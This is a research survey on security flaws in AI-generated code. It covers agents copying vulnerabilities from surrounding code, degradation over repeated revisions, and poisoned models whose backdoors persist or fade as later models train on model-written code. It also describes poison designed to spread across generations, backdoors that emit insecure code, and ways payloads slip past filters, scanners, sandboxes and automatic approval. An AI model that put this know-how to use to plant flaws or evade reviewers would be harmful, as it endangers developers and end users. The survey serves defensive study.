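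In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what agents can do and what they do by default. They tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same Qwen model. Agents that were shown a failed security test fixed the code in 85.7% of cases. But in a new session, they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

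Keeping the repair in the same conversation lowered the rate from 36.7% to 13.9% on a variant of the original problem, but it didn't help with a different problem that carried the same kind of risk. The study followed only 14 task sequences and one underlying model, so the rates may not hold for other agents. Still, the results suggest that fixing a vulnerability once won't stop an agent from writing it again elsewhere.

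### Telling agents to fit in or to take care

When Sun and colleagues also told agents to follow the project's structure and style, the agents copied more. In the web applications, this increased both the benefit of secure neighbours and the harm from insecure ones. For GLM 5.3, the fall caused by insecure neighbours doubled to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings widened to between 39 and 55 points.

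In the web applications, some agents were warned not to bring in bugs from existing code. Compared with no instruction, the warning removed the harm from insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Warned agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell secure code from insecure code.

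A general reminder to follow good security practice worked better for some models. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% when the surrounding code was secure and to 68%, a gain of 26 points, when it was insecure. That still left a gap of 32 points. With either the warning or the reminder, the gap was at least 11 points for all five models.

Reminders were less useful in Guo and colleagues' study. A one-line reminder lowered the rate of repeated flaws only from 27.5% to 25.3%, which could be chance. Restating the security principle relevant to that kind of code lowered the rate to 16.7%, but someone has to know which principle matters before the agent starts.

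### Code that a model revises again and again

Flaws can also build up when a model keeps rewriting the same program. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) tested this in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed a security check, then asked the model to revise each one ten times with no human input between rounds. They did this with four kinds of request, for faster code, more features, better security or just an improvement, producing 400 versions.

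The code averaged 2.1 flaws per version at first, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features produced 158 of the 387 distinct vulnerabilities, and requests for better security produced 38. In one case, a request for faster code led the model to remove a memory check in the first round. The original code was secure, so the model wasn't copying from a bad example, but each round started from the previous round's output, so an early mistake could remain and lead to others.

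The study's best-known result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but Shukla and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The original code had no known vulnerabilities, so it can't be the baseline, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rising averages are better evidence that the code got worse.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs. Each model completed 96 sequences of revisions, and the researchers used a static analyser to count flaws after ten rounds.

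| Model | Flaws counted | Sequences that ended with more flaws | Average change per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 43.7% | Not given |
| GPT-5-Nano | Critical and high | 10.5% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Critical and high | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Critical and high | 4.2% | −0.13 |

The GPT-4o result supports the earlier study. The other three models look much better, though part of the difference comes from counting only serious flaws. On average, their programs contained about as many serious flaws at the end as at the start.

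However, the analyser missed some of the damage. In one sequence, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that checked users' input, and the analyser reported nothing new. Rejecting every revision that failed the scan didn't solve this. A second model reviewed GPT-5-Nano's code and found that hidden security problems had increased since the start in 20.8% of sequences with that rule, compared with 12.5% without it.

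Other experiments show that repeated revision can improve security. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave five open models a security scanner's findings after each attempt. The share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43% over three rounds, mostly in the first. The same scanner produced both the feedback and the final scores, so the models may have learned partly to satisfy the scanner rather than to write more secure code.

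A longer conversation can also make code less reliable without making much more of it insecure. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks given in a single request with the same tasks spread over three requests. For Claude Opus 4, the share of programs that worked and were secure fell from 51.9% to 40.0%. The share that worked but were insecure rose only from 12.7% to about 13.1%, so most of the loss came from programs that no longer worked.

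The effect of repeated revision on security therefore depends on the model, the request and the feedback, and the 37.6% figure is a poor guide to what current agents will do.

### How far one flaw might spread

Sun and colleagues warn that each copied vulnerability can become a model for the next, making a project steadily less secure. Their experiments cover only one step of this process. Shukla and colleagues followed ten steps, but on isolated pieces of code that nobody else was working on. Neither study measured how vulnerabilities accumulate over months in a real repository.

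A rough calculation shows what copying alone might do. In the C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time with secure surroundings and 58% with insecure ones. Suppose every failure is a vulnerable function, nobody repairs anything, and the failure rate rises in a straight line with the share of similar functions that are vulnerable:

chance that the next function is vulnerable = 9% + 49% × share already vulnerable

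If one of ten similar functions is vulnerable, the next one an agent adds has a 13.9% chance of being vulnerable. The table shows the average result after agents have added 90 more functions.

| Vulnerable among the first 10 | Vulnerable among 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 12 |
| 1 | about 15 |
| 10 | about 43 |

The single flaw in the second row accounts for about three of the 15, the original and two copies. In the last row, the number of vulnerable functions grows but their share falls from 100% to 43%, because agents don't copy every flaw and the secure functions they write become examples too. Under these assumptions, the share would eventually approach 18%, whatever the starting share. Sun and colleagues didn't test the mixtures in between, so the straight line is a guess. Repairs would lower all of these numbers.

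Copying would still help an attacker. Sun and colleagues didn't study deliberately planted vulnerabilities, but they point out that planting them would exploit the same mechanism. A poisoned model might need to write its flaw into a project only once, because clean models could then copy it without any trigger. Developers who switched to a clean model and found the original flaw would still have to search for copies.

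Agents also repeat code that they wrote themselves. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) describes a program that Claude Opus 4.7 extended in stages. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and by the end it had a separate pair of nearly identical blocks for each of seven options. The example concerns code quality, but a security flaw in such a block might have to be fixed in up to 14 places.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from real projects. It examined about 302,600 commits by AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. Of the problems introduced by those commits that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version. Most of the problems found (89.3%) were signs of poor design, not bugs or security flaws, and developers had had less time to fix the recent ones.

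The flaws that remain could serve as examples for later agents, but Liu and colleagues didn't check whether any later code copied them. To find out, researchers would need to know which files an agent had read before it wrote each new flaw, and a project's commit history doesn't normally record that.

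## Do planted vulnerabilities grow or fade as models train on model-written code?

An agent can copy a flaw from the project it is working on without any retraining. Flaws can also spread more slowly through training data, when a model writes vulnerable code, its users publish that code, and the developer of a later model trains on it. If each generation of models repeated the flaw more often than the last, a single act of poisoning could do growing harm for years, whereas a flaw that each generation repeated less often would die out even if nobody found it.

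Experiments suggest that ordinary planted backdoors fade, but that an attacker can design poison that persists. These experiments were much simpler than how code actually moves through GitHub, and none tracked a planted vulnerability.

### From one model's code to the next model

Suppose a poisoned model uses ECB, an unsafe encryption mode, whenever it writes an encryption routine. A user's agent adds such a routine to a public project and commits it. A crawler copies the project into an archive of source code. A developer removes duplicates, broken files and other unwanted material from the archive, then trains a new model on the rest. The new model's training data contains more programs that use ECB than it would have without the attack.

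The flaw can disappear at any of these steps. Users discard much of what agents write, many companies keep their code private, and a colleague or a filter may catch the flaw.

Public repositories are more likely to pass vulnerable code to later models than harmful commands. An agent runs a command and then commits the files it has changed, so the command itself usually doesn't appear in the project. It could still reach a later model if a developer trains on recorded agent sessions, as in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues.

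Developers also train new models on the answers of existing ones, without first publishing those answers. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers now use such synthetic data in almost every stage of building a language model. This loop is much shorter, and it is the one researchers have tested.

### How much public code do models write?

The strength of the loop depends on how much of the training data comes from models. That share is hard to estimate because a finished program doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

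One method is to count the files whose authors credit an AI tool. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot", and got 82,413 results for four tools. After removing duplicates, text files, very short files and files in languages their security scanner couldn't read, they had 10,387 files, and analysed the 7,703 in which the credit appeared in a code comment.

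That number is tiny for a site with hundreds of millions of repositories. It is certainly too low, because most people don't credit the tool they used, the search covered only English phrases, and GitHub's search leaves out large files.

Converting the count into a share also requires knowing how often people credit the model. The 10,387 files would represent about a million model-written files if one in 100 carried a credit, and about ten million if one in 1,000 did.

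Counts of coding agents' work have a similar weakness, because they depend on signatures that developers can remove. Companies can measure their own code more reliably, as Google and Anthropic have done, but much of that code is private and wouldn't enter a public training set.

None of these figures gives the model-written share of public code. That share has probably risen a great deal since February 2024, when most of today's coding agents didn't exist, so the calculations below use several values.

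Schreiber and Tippe's scanner found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of the AI-credited files. It found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of the Python files and about 9% of the JavaScript files. The study didn't scan human-written files for comparison, so it can't show whether models make public code less secure. But it confirms that later models can learn from flawed model-written code.

### A formula for growth and decay

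A simple formula tracks how common a pattern is from one generation of training data to the next:

x(t+1) = (1 − a)h + a·s·k·x(t)

Here x(t) is the share of files in generation t that contain the pattern, h is the pattern's rate in new human-written code, and a is the model-written share of the new data. s is the chance that a model-written file with the pattern survives the filters, relative to other files. k measures how strongly models repeat the pattern. If 1% of the training files contain it, k is 1 when 1% of the model's own files contain it and 3 when 3% do.

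Suppose an attacker plants a flaw once, in 1,000 of every million files, and human programmers never write it (h = 0). Models write half of the new code (a = 0.5), and 90% of the flawed files survive filtering (s = 0.9). With k = 1, each generation has 45% as many flawed files as the one before. With k = 3, each generation has 35% more than the one before.

| Generation | Flawed files per million, k = 1 | Flawed files per million, k = 3 |
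|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 203 | 1,823 |
| 3 | 91 | 2,460 |
| 4 | 41 | 3,322 |
| 5 | 18 | 4,484 |

The flaw grows when a·s·k is greater than 1 and fades when it is less than 1. When models write more code, the flaw can grow even if they exaggerate the pattern less.

| Model-written share (a) | Share of the flaw left after one generation, k = 1 | Value of k above which the flaw grows |
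|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 11.1 |
| 30% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 81% | 1.2 |

These numbers assume that filters remove a tenth of the flawed files, but filters may remove fewer. The faulty code that Zhang and colleagues tested passed almost as often as ordinary code, which would put s at about 0.98.

Accidental flaws behave differently because people keep writing them. When a·s·k is below 1, the rate of such a flaw settles at (1 − a)h / (1 − a·s·k). With a = 0.5, s = 0.9 and k = 1, that is 0.91h, slightly below the human rate. With k = 2, it is five times the human rate. Models could therefore greatly increase the rate of a common mistake without any attacker.

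A k of 2 is plausible for common mistakes. If 30% of programmers and every model left out a safety check, k would be 3.3. In one task in their benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that all six models made the same serious mistake, but they don't report how often people make it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that k is constant. Many coding tools favour the model's most probable option. If a tool always chose that option, rare flaws would vanish and common ones would replace the alternatives. A flaw with a probability of 1% would never appear, while one with a probability of 60% would appear every time.

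Poisoning experiments also show sharp thresholds. In one test by Boisvert and colleagues, 20 more poisoned samples took an attack from almost never working to nearly always working. A planted flaw might therefore keep spreading while enough copies reach the next training set, then suddenly stop when too few do. The threshold may also be a number of files rather than a percentage, as Souly and colleagues found for a cruder backdoor. In that case, a flaw could shrink as a share of all code and still appear in enough files to affect the next model.

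Training sets also keep old code, whereas the formula assumes that all code is replaced in each generation. Keeping old code slows the change but doesn't reverse it. If a developer kept the old files and added an equal amount of new code, the share of flawed files would fall by 27.5% per generation instead of 55% with k = 1, and grow by 17.5% instead of 35% with k = 3.

Another simplification is that all models behave alike. If an attacker poisons one open model that writes 2% of all model-written code, only that 2% can carry the flaw at first. With the other values unchanged and k = 3, the flaw's share of the next public training set would be 2.7% of its share in the poisoned model's own training data, compared with 135% if every model were poisoned.

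Once someone identifies a flaw, developers can repair their projects and filters can search for it, which lowers s. An attacker can respond by planting more flawed files. With a·s·k at 0.45, if an attacker added the same number every generation, the total would level off at about 1.8 times that number, so a flaw that would otherwise fade could persist.

### Why ordinary backdoors fade

Liang and colleagues tested whether poison passes from one model to the next through synthetic data. They fine-tuned the open, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then gave it ordinary requests that the attacker hadn't chosen and measured the infection rate, which is the share of its answers that carried the poisoned content.

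The experiments covered five known backdoor methods with three payloads each. When the trigger was present, 13 of the 15 combinations had success rates of at least 84%. But the infection rate was between 0.00% and 0.45%. Three tasks without a trigger, such as making the model believe a false mathematical fact, had infection rates of up to 1.10%. The paper's text puts the rate below 0.1%, but six of the 15 backdoor results in its tables are higher.

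Ordinary requests rarely trigger the backdoor. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million requests from three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% were related to the poisoned topics they checked. A model can be thoroughly poisoned on one narrow subject and still produce almost entirely clean training data, because few people ask about that subject. Adding more poison wouldn't help the attacker, who doesn't control the requests.

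These results give a rough value for k. For the backdoors, poison that made up 2% of the training data appeared in at most 0.45% of the answers, so k was at most about 0.2. For the tasks without a trigger, k was at most 0.55. Both values are well below what growth would require, even if models wrote all the new code.

However, the result depends on how much poison the researchers used. If a poison share of 0.01% had produced the same 0.45% infection rate, k would have been 45. Pretraining attacks use far smaller shares than 2%, so these low values of k may not apply to them.

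### Poison designed to spread

Liang and colleagues then designed poisoned data to persist when models train on model-written output. They placed the payload inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, rather than in separate poisoned examples, so the model learned to include it whatever the request. The table compares infection rates, again with 2% of the training data poisoned.

| Type of attack | Ordinary poison | Poison designed to spread |
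|---|---|---|
| No trigger, three tasks | 0.00% to 1.10% | Up to 62%, 86% and 88% |
| Backdoors, 15 combinations | 0.00% to 0.45% | 22% to 67% |

In the best case, the poisoned share of the data rose from 2% to 88% in one generation, growing by a factor (k) of about 44. No pattern can keep growing at that rate, because its share can't exceed 100%.

The researchers also trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's answers. The success rate of ordinary poison fell sharply after the first generation, while the spreading version's rate stayed stable or rose.

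Backdoors made to spread often worked less reliably in the first poisoned model, and in one case success fell from 100% to 18.5%. Mixing ordinary and spreading poison recovered most of that loss, but Liang and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee high success in later models.

Such an attack would also be hard to keep secret, because a payload in more than half of a model's ordinary answers is easy to notice. An ordinary backdoor stays hidden by appearing rarely. Automatic detection was less dependable. A detector that looked for abrupt, unexpected wording found 87.2% of the crudely inserted payloads but only 29.2% of those in a disguised version, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

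The infection rate also counts any answer that contains the payload, even if the answer also contradicts it. In one published example, the answer included the false value for a mathematical constant, followed by a note that the number belonged to a different constant.

All of these tests used text rather than code, and the synthetic data went straight into the next model without passing through public repositories, human programmers or crawlers. An encryption flaw can also appear only in programs that encrypt something, while a stray sentence can appear in an essay on any subject. So the high infection rates probably don't carry over to planted vulnerabilities.

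### Narrow and broad triggers in code

Whether a planted vulnerability fades depends partly on how often its trigger appears in code that people publish. Suppose ten of every million training files are poisoned, a is still 0.5, and s is still 0.9. The numbers below are invented.

| Trigger and response | New model-written files with the trigger, per million | Files with the flaw, per million | k | a·s·k |
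|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's name, flaw follows 50% of the time | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Any encryption code, flaw follows 1% of the time | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Any encryption code, flaw follows 10% of the time | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 4.5 |

A backdoor aimed at one company almost disappears and is unlikely to pass to later models by itself, because few outsiders write code that mentions the company. That hardly matters to an attacker who wants to reach only that company through the first poisoned model.

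A flaw meant to appear whenever a model writes encryption code has a better chance of growing, but the training data also contains clean encryption code. If there are 1,000 encryption files per million and ten of them are poisoned, a model that reproduced this mix would write the flaw in 1% of its encryption code, and the flaw would fade. It grows only if the poisoned files influence the model more than their number suggests.

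Attackers design their files to have that kind of influence, for example by varying the wording, but copies written by a model may not keep that design. The number of flawed files might then rise once, from ten per million to 45, and fall to 20 and then nine as k dropped back to 1. Agents that copy flaws from the project around them could slow this decline by adding copies that the trigger alone wouldn't have produced.

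### Models that review their own training data

Filters could stop a flaw from returning, but only if they detect it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared three ways of selecting model-written code for training. With no review, the next model trained on everything. With external review, fixed rules checked either that the code compiled or that it wasn't too short or repetitive. With self-review, the model scored its own code, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring quarter.

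The self-review scores came from two methods. One measured perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well, and the other compared how strongly the model favoured the labels "good" and "bad". In each of five rounds, the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 selected samples.

The table shows the share of short Python tasks that each model solved on two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For external review and self-review, it gives the method with the highest final HumanEval+ score.

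| Model | Before | No review | External review | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 17.1% / 29.4% | 7.3% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 3.4% | 10.4% / 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% / 58.2% | 4.3% / 8.2% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 12.2% / 7.1% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% / 49.2% | 10.4% / 17.2% | 9.2% / 9.8% | 12.2% / 6.6% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% / 38.8% | 13.4% / 21.4% | 17.1% / 9.0% | 13.4% / 17.5% |

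Every model got worse under every kind of review. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, the unreviewed versions of StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better than the reviewed ones in the table. The results therefore don't show that external review is consistently best.

They may also exaggerate the damage from repetition. Without review, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round, which was most of its total decline. Fine-tuning on 5,000 samples may do harm even when people wrote them. A comparison with human-written samples would help separate that harm from the effect of training on model-written code.

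Chance probably matters too. When Song and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the compile check's decisions, the share of the original HumanEval score that remained fell from 23.0% to 4.1%. When they reversed 20%, the share was 25.7%. More errors shouldn't improve a filter, so differences of this size may mean little.

### Why self-review can stop filtering

Song and colleagues also prove when self-review becomes useless. If p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) is the probability that the reviewer accepts it, the share of program c in the accepted data is:

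q(c) = p(c)·r(c) / Z

Z is the overall share of programs that the reviewer accepts. Suppose a model writes the safe version of a routine 80% of the time and an unsafe version 20% of the time. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the safe versions and 30% of the unsafe ones lowers the unsafe share to 7.7%. A reviewer that accepts 60% of both rejects 40% of the code but leaves the unsafe share at 20%. This doesn't change what the next model learns, because r(c) equals Z for every program and so q(c) equals p(c).

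A model that reviews its own work may come to give all its usual output the same score, because it tends to approve of the kind of code it writes. The proof shows what follows if this happens, but does not show that it must happen.

The experimental evidence is mixed. By the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the code accepted by self-review passed an execution test, about the same as unreviewed code (33.4%) and far below code that passed the compile check (89.8%). Self-review had evidently stopped selecting for code that runs. SantaCoder's scores fell over five rounds, while the share of code that passed the perplexity check rose from 16.7% to 23.5%.

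The abstract also reports rising acceptance scores for the method based on "good" and "bad" labels. The paper's tables can't confirm this, because that method always kept exactly 25% of the code.

Song and colleagues measured whether code worked, not whether it was secure, and they didn't plant a vulnerability. But the same formula applies to any reviewer that treats safe and unsafe code alike, so an external check limits a planted flaw only if it tests for that kind of flaw. A compile check, for example, would leave the share of programs that use ECB unchanged, because they compile just as well as programs that use CBC.

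A backdoor could also undermine a reviewer that seems reliable. Song and colleagues show that self-review gives nearly the same training data as external review if the two assign similar scores to every program, including rare ones. A poisoned model could agree with an external reviewer on almost every program and still approve its own payload.

### Ten generations without review

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, ran a longer test with a smaller model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Python samples, had it write 50,000 new ones, and trained the next generation on those. They repeated this for ten generations without adding human code.

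Evertz and colleagues measured the change by calculating the perplexity of each generation's code under the original fine-tuned model. Both the average and the spread increased, so later models' code was less predictable to the original model on average, and its predictability varied more. They warn that such deterioration could introduce subtle bugs or vulnerabilities, but they didn't count either.

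This deterioration, called model collapse, could remove a planted flaw along with other rare patterns. Suppose a model writes a certain flaw in one of every 50,000 samples. A new dataset of 50,000 samples would have about a 37% chance of containing no copy for the next model to learn from. In a public training set of 500 million files, the same rate would produce about 10,000 copies, so the flaw would almost never disappear by chance. Small closed experiments can therefore lose rare flaws that would survive in public code.

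## What can take the place of human review?

People usually see a payload only after the model has produced it. Automated safeguards can act earlier, on the training data or the finished model, and again when the agent runs a command or submits code. Cleaning the data makes payloads rarer, which lowers e in the earlier formula. Checks on commands and code catch more of them, which raises d, and limits on the agent's access reduce the loss, L.

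### Removing poison from the training data

A developer can record where and when it got each training file. If a source turns out to be hostile, the developer can use the record to find which files to remove and which models have already trained on them. Searching for copies of known bad text works less well. One service that Zhang and colleagues studied generates new faulty text for every request, and all 14 of its pages in Common Crawl were different.

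Source records help only if someone knows which sources are hostile. Zhang and colleagues found their three sites through posts on Reddit. A blocklist compiled from those posts would have missed two other sites they checked, which were run by the developer of a similar tool. Those two sites accounted for 4,353 documents in the archive, or 88.5% of the generated material found there.

Filters assess the text itself, but many measure its quality rather than its truth. One common quality filter would have kept 42.6% of the service's faulty text and only 11.2% of real English web pages, perhaps because the faulty text resembles technical documentation. The code filter barely lowered the share of files affected by errors, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% among those that passed.

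Detectors designed to find poison have also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example. Most set-ups found no poison, and the best one missed more than half of it. The poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

These misses matter because an attack may need very few poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to create a simple backdoor.

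| Poisoned documents before filtering | Left by a filter that catches 90% | Left by a filter that catches 99% | Catch rate needed to leave fewer than 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Over 75% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Over 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.75% |

A filter that misses some poison is still useful, since one that catches 90% forces the attacker to plant ten times as much. This most hinders attacks that need a lot of poison, such as the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues, which got its best results with about 500,000 documents. False alarms do little harm here because developers already discard most web pages, but they would matter if the filter removed most of the text on a useful subject, such as shell commands.

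Rewriting all the training data removes the need to decide which examples are poisoned. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training, guided by similar examples from a harmless collection. They tested this method on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five backdoors that make a model answer dangerous requests.

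| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time in one test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.68 minutes |
| Rewriting, guided by harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.48 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.34 minutes |
| A modified training method | 68.6% | 9.15 minutes |
| Checking the output as the model generates it | 49.0% | 33.67 minutes |

Guided rewriting added 38.5% to the running time and didn't lower any model's average score on seven general benchmarks. But the attacks still succeeded almost a third of the time, and the rate ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% depending on the model.

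Halloran and Bhatt didn't test insecure code, which is probably harder to clean. A rewriting model can easily recognise a dangerous request, but to remove a call to ECB encryption, it would have to identify the mode as unsafe and replace it without breaking the program. To clean a pretraining corpus, it would also have to generate about as much text as the corpus contains. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting for style, which removed most artificial triggers but left most plain claims.

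### Testing the model for backdoors

Normal benchmarks are almost useless for detecting a backdoor because the tests don't contain its trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored as well as a clean one. If a trigger occurs in one of every million requests, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 1% chance of including it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and found much the same. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of clean models' scores. Scores on one of the four, a truthfulness test, moved by up to 10%, but some backdoors raised them and others lowered them. A tester would need a clean version of the model to notice the change.

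Testers therefore have to search for the trigger itself. Microsoft built a scanner for this, based on the finding in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to output some of this memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then inserts each phrase into a prompt and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

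*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code. These backdoors are harder to detect because the insecure code differs from program to program, which makes the output less predictable.

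The scanner also needs the model's weights. Microsoft says it doesn't work on models available only through an online service. Most users of commercial agents therefore can't run it, but the agents' developers could.

Trial and error can find a trigger only if it is among the strings tried. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on each backdoored model, and they already knew what bad behaviour to look for. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but in one of those 14, 97% of the random tokens also changed the model's answer, so its rank was not informative. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger without a list never found it.

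A trigger can also be a situation with no fixed wording, such as working for a certain company. Qin, Hua and colleagues could identify such triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. A search can still give a useful warning without finding the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a group of phrases close in meaning to one model's trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester who saw them would know what to investigate.

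### Limiting what a command can do

If a backdoor gets through, the harness and the systems around it can still limit the damage from a harmful command. Most of the evidence for these limits comes from real incidents.

Running the agent in an isolated container keeps a poisoned command away from the developer's own files and browser. This is somewhat less convenient, since the user has to supply whatever the agent needs, and it works only if the command can't escape the container. The AI Now Institute points to two vulnerabilities found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026.

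Giving an agent only the privileges it needs limits what a poisoned command can do. An agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need a publishing token or the kind of storage that Cline's agent shared with the release job. Somebody has to work out the permissions for each task, and an agent with too few will stop halfway.

Network limits let the agent contact only sites on an approved list. A list that left out the attacker's server would have stopped the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But most coding agents need GitHub, and a list that allowed it would not have stopped the Nx malware from posting stolen credentials to a repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

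Short-lived credentials expire before a slow attacker can use them. In the case Mandiant investigated, the intruder used stolen GitHub access two days after the theft, by which time a one-hour token would have expired. Expiry does little against an automated attack such as the TanStack worm, which published its malicious packages within minutes.

Human approval is best kept for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting live data or publishing a release. Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands more often early in a session than after many prompts, so asking for approval less often may help, but even the early rate was poor. Automatic approval can't fully replace human review. The AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that automatic approval failed in both Claude Code and Codex on a hostile repository.

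### Checking the code

A static analyser applies the same rules to every line and takes little effort to run. A rule against ECB will flag a call that uses it, whether a person, a clean model or a poisoned model wrote the call. However, attackers can run public analysers too, and CodeBreaker's rewritten payloads got past several. Analysers can also fail to detect missing code, such as the input check deleted in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

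Security tests run the program and try something it should refuse. They can catch flaws that ordinary tests miss, as they often did in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Those researchers knew which flaw to test for, but in a new program somebody has to think of the attack before a test can check for it.

AI reviewers can look for flaws that nobody has written a rule or test for, but their results vary widely. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, GitHub Copilot nearly always fixed one flaw but often missed another. Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for errors in the faulty service's text and code. The models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with one another was 0.92.

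False alarms are also a problem. The AI agents that Deng and colleagues used to search live apps for flaws produced about nine reports for every flaw the researchers confirmed. Many reports were duplicates, so the false-alarm rate was lower than this ratio suggests, but a person or a program still had to sort them.

### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same flaw

Two safeguards protect a program best when they miss different flaws. A model that reviews code may have been trained on much the same public code as the model that wrote it. If that public code usually leaves out a safety check, the writing model may omit it too, and the reviewing model may fail to flag the omission.

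Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from older research on software reliability:

chance that a flaw gets through = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the writer makes them. In this invented example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard.

| Task | Writer leaves a flaw | Reviewer misses the flaw | Flaw gets through |
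|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 35% | 70% | 24.5% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 12.5% |

Flaws get through on 12.5% of tasks, rather than the 8% expected from multiplying the two averages, because the reviewer does worst where the writer makes the most mistakes. The reviewer misses 62.5% of this writer's flaws but would miss 40% of flaws spread evenly over the tasks. Ghanem proposes the ratio of these rates, here about 1.6, as a measure of shared blind spots. A ratio of 1 would mean that the writer and reviewer fail independently.

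If the same model writes and reviews the code, a backdoor planted by poisoning might affect both jobs. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps only partly, because both companies may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. A static analyser with fixed rules doesn't learn from web pages, so it can independently check for the flaws its rules cover.

It isn't settled whether models share blind spots. Ghanem cites studies in which different coding agents made the same mistakes, but only hypothesizes that models fail together when they build, defend and attack software. Sun and colleagues' agents could usually identify the flaw in their own vulnerable code when asked about bugs, so a model can sometimes find its own mistakes. People share blind spots too, and in Oh and colleagues' study, nearly all the developers without an AI tool made the same database mistake.

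### A harmful command and a missing check

If backdoored agents try 500 times to download and run an attacker's script, an automatic reviewer that blocks 89% of the commands, the rate in Anthropic's test, lets 55 through. If every agent runs in a container that can contact only approved sites, none of those 55 can fetch the script. If one container in ten has an open network, the script runs five or six times, with whatever credentials those containers hold. Because the 500 commands are nearly identical, the reviewer might instead block almost all of them or almost none, which is a good reason to limit network access as well.

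Suppose a poisoned model adds a page where customers can download their invoices. The code checks that the visitor is logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor, so any customer can read other people's invoices.

| Safeguard | Command that downloads a script | Page that shows other people's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or rewriting the training data | May remove the attacker's address | May remove the planted examples, but ordinary code contains the same mistake |
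| Scanning the model | Fairly good chance, because the output is fixed | Lower chance, because the code varies |
| Approving actions | Can block the command | Unlikely to help, because editing a file is routine |
| Isolation and network limits | Limit the damage or stop the download | No effect once the page is live |
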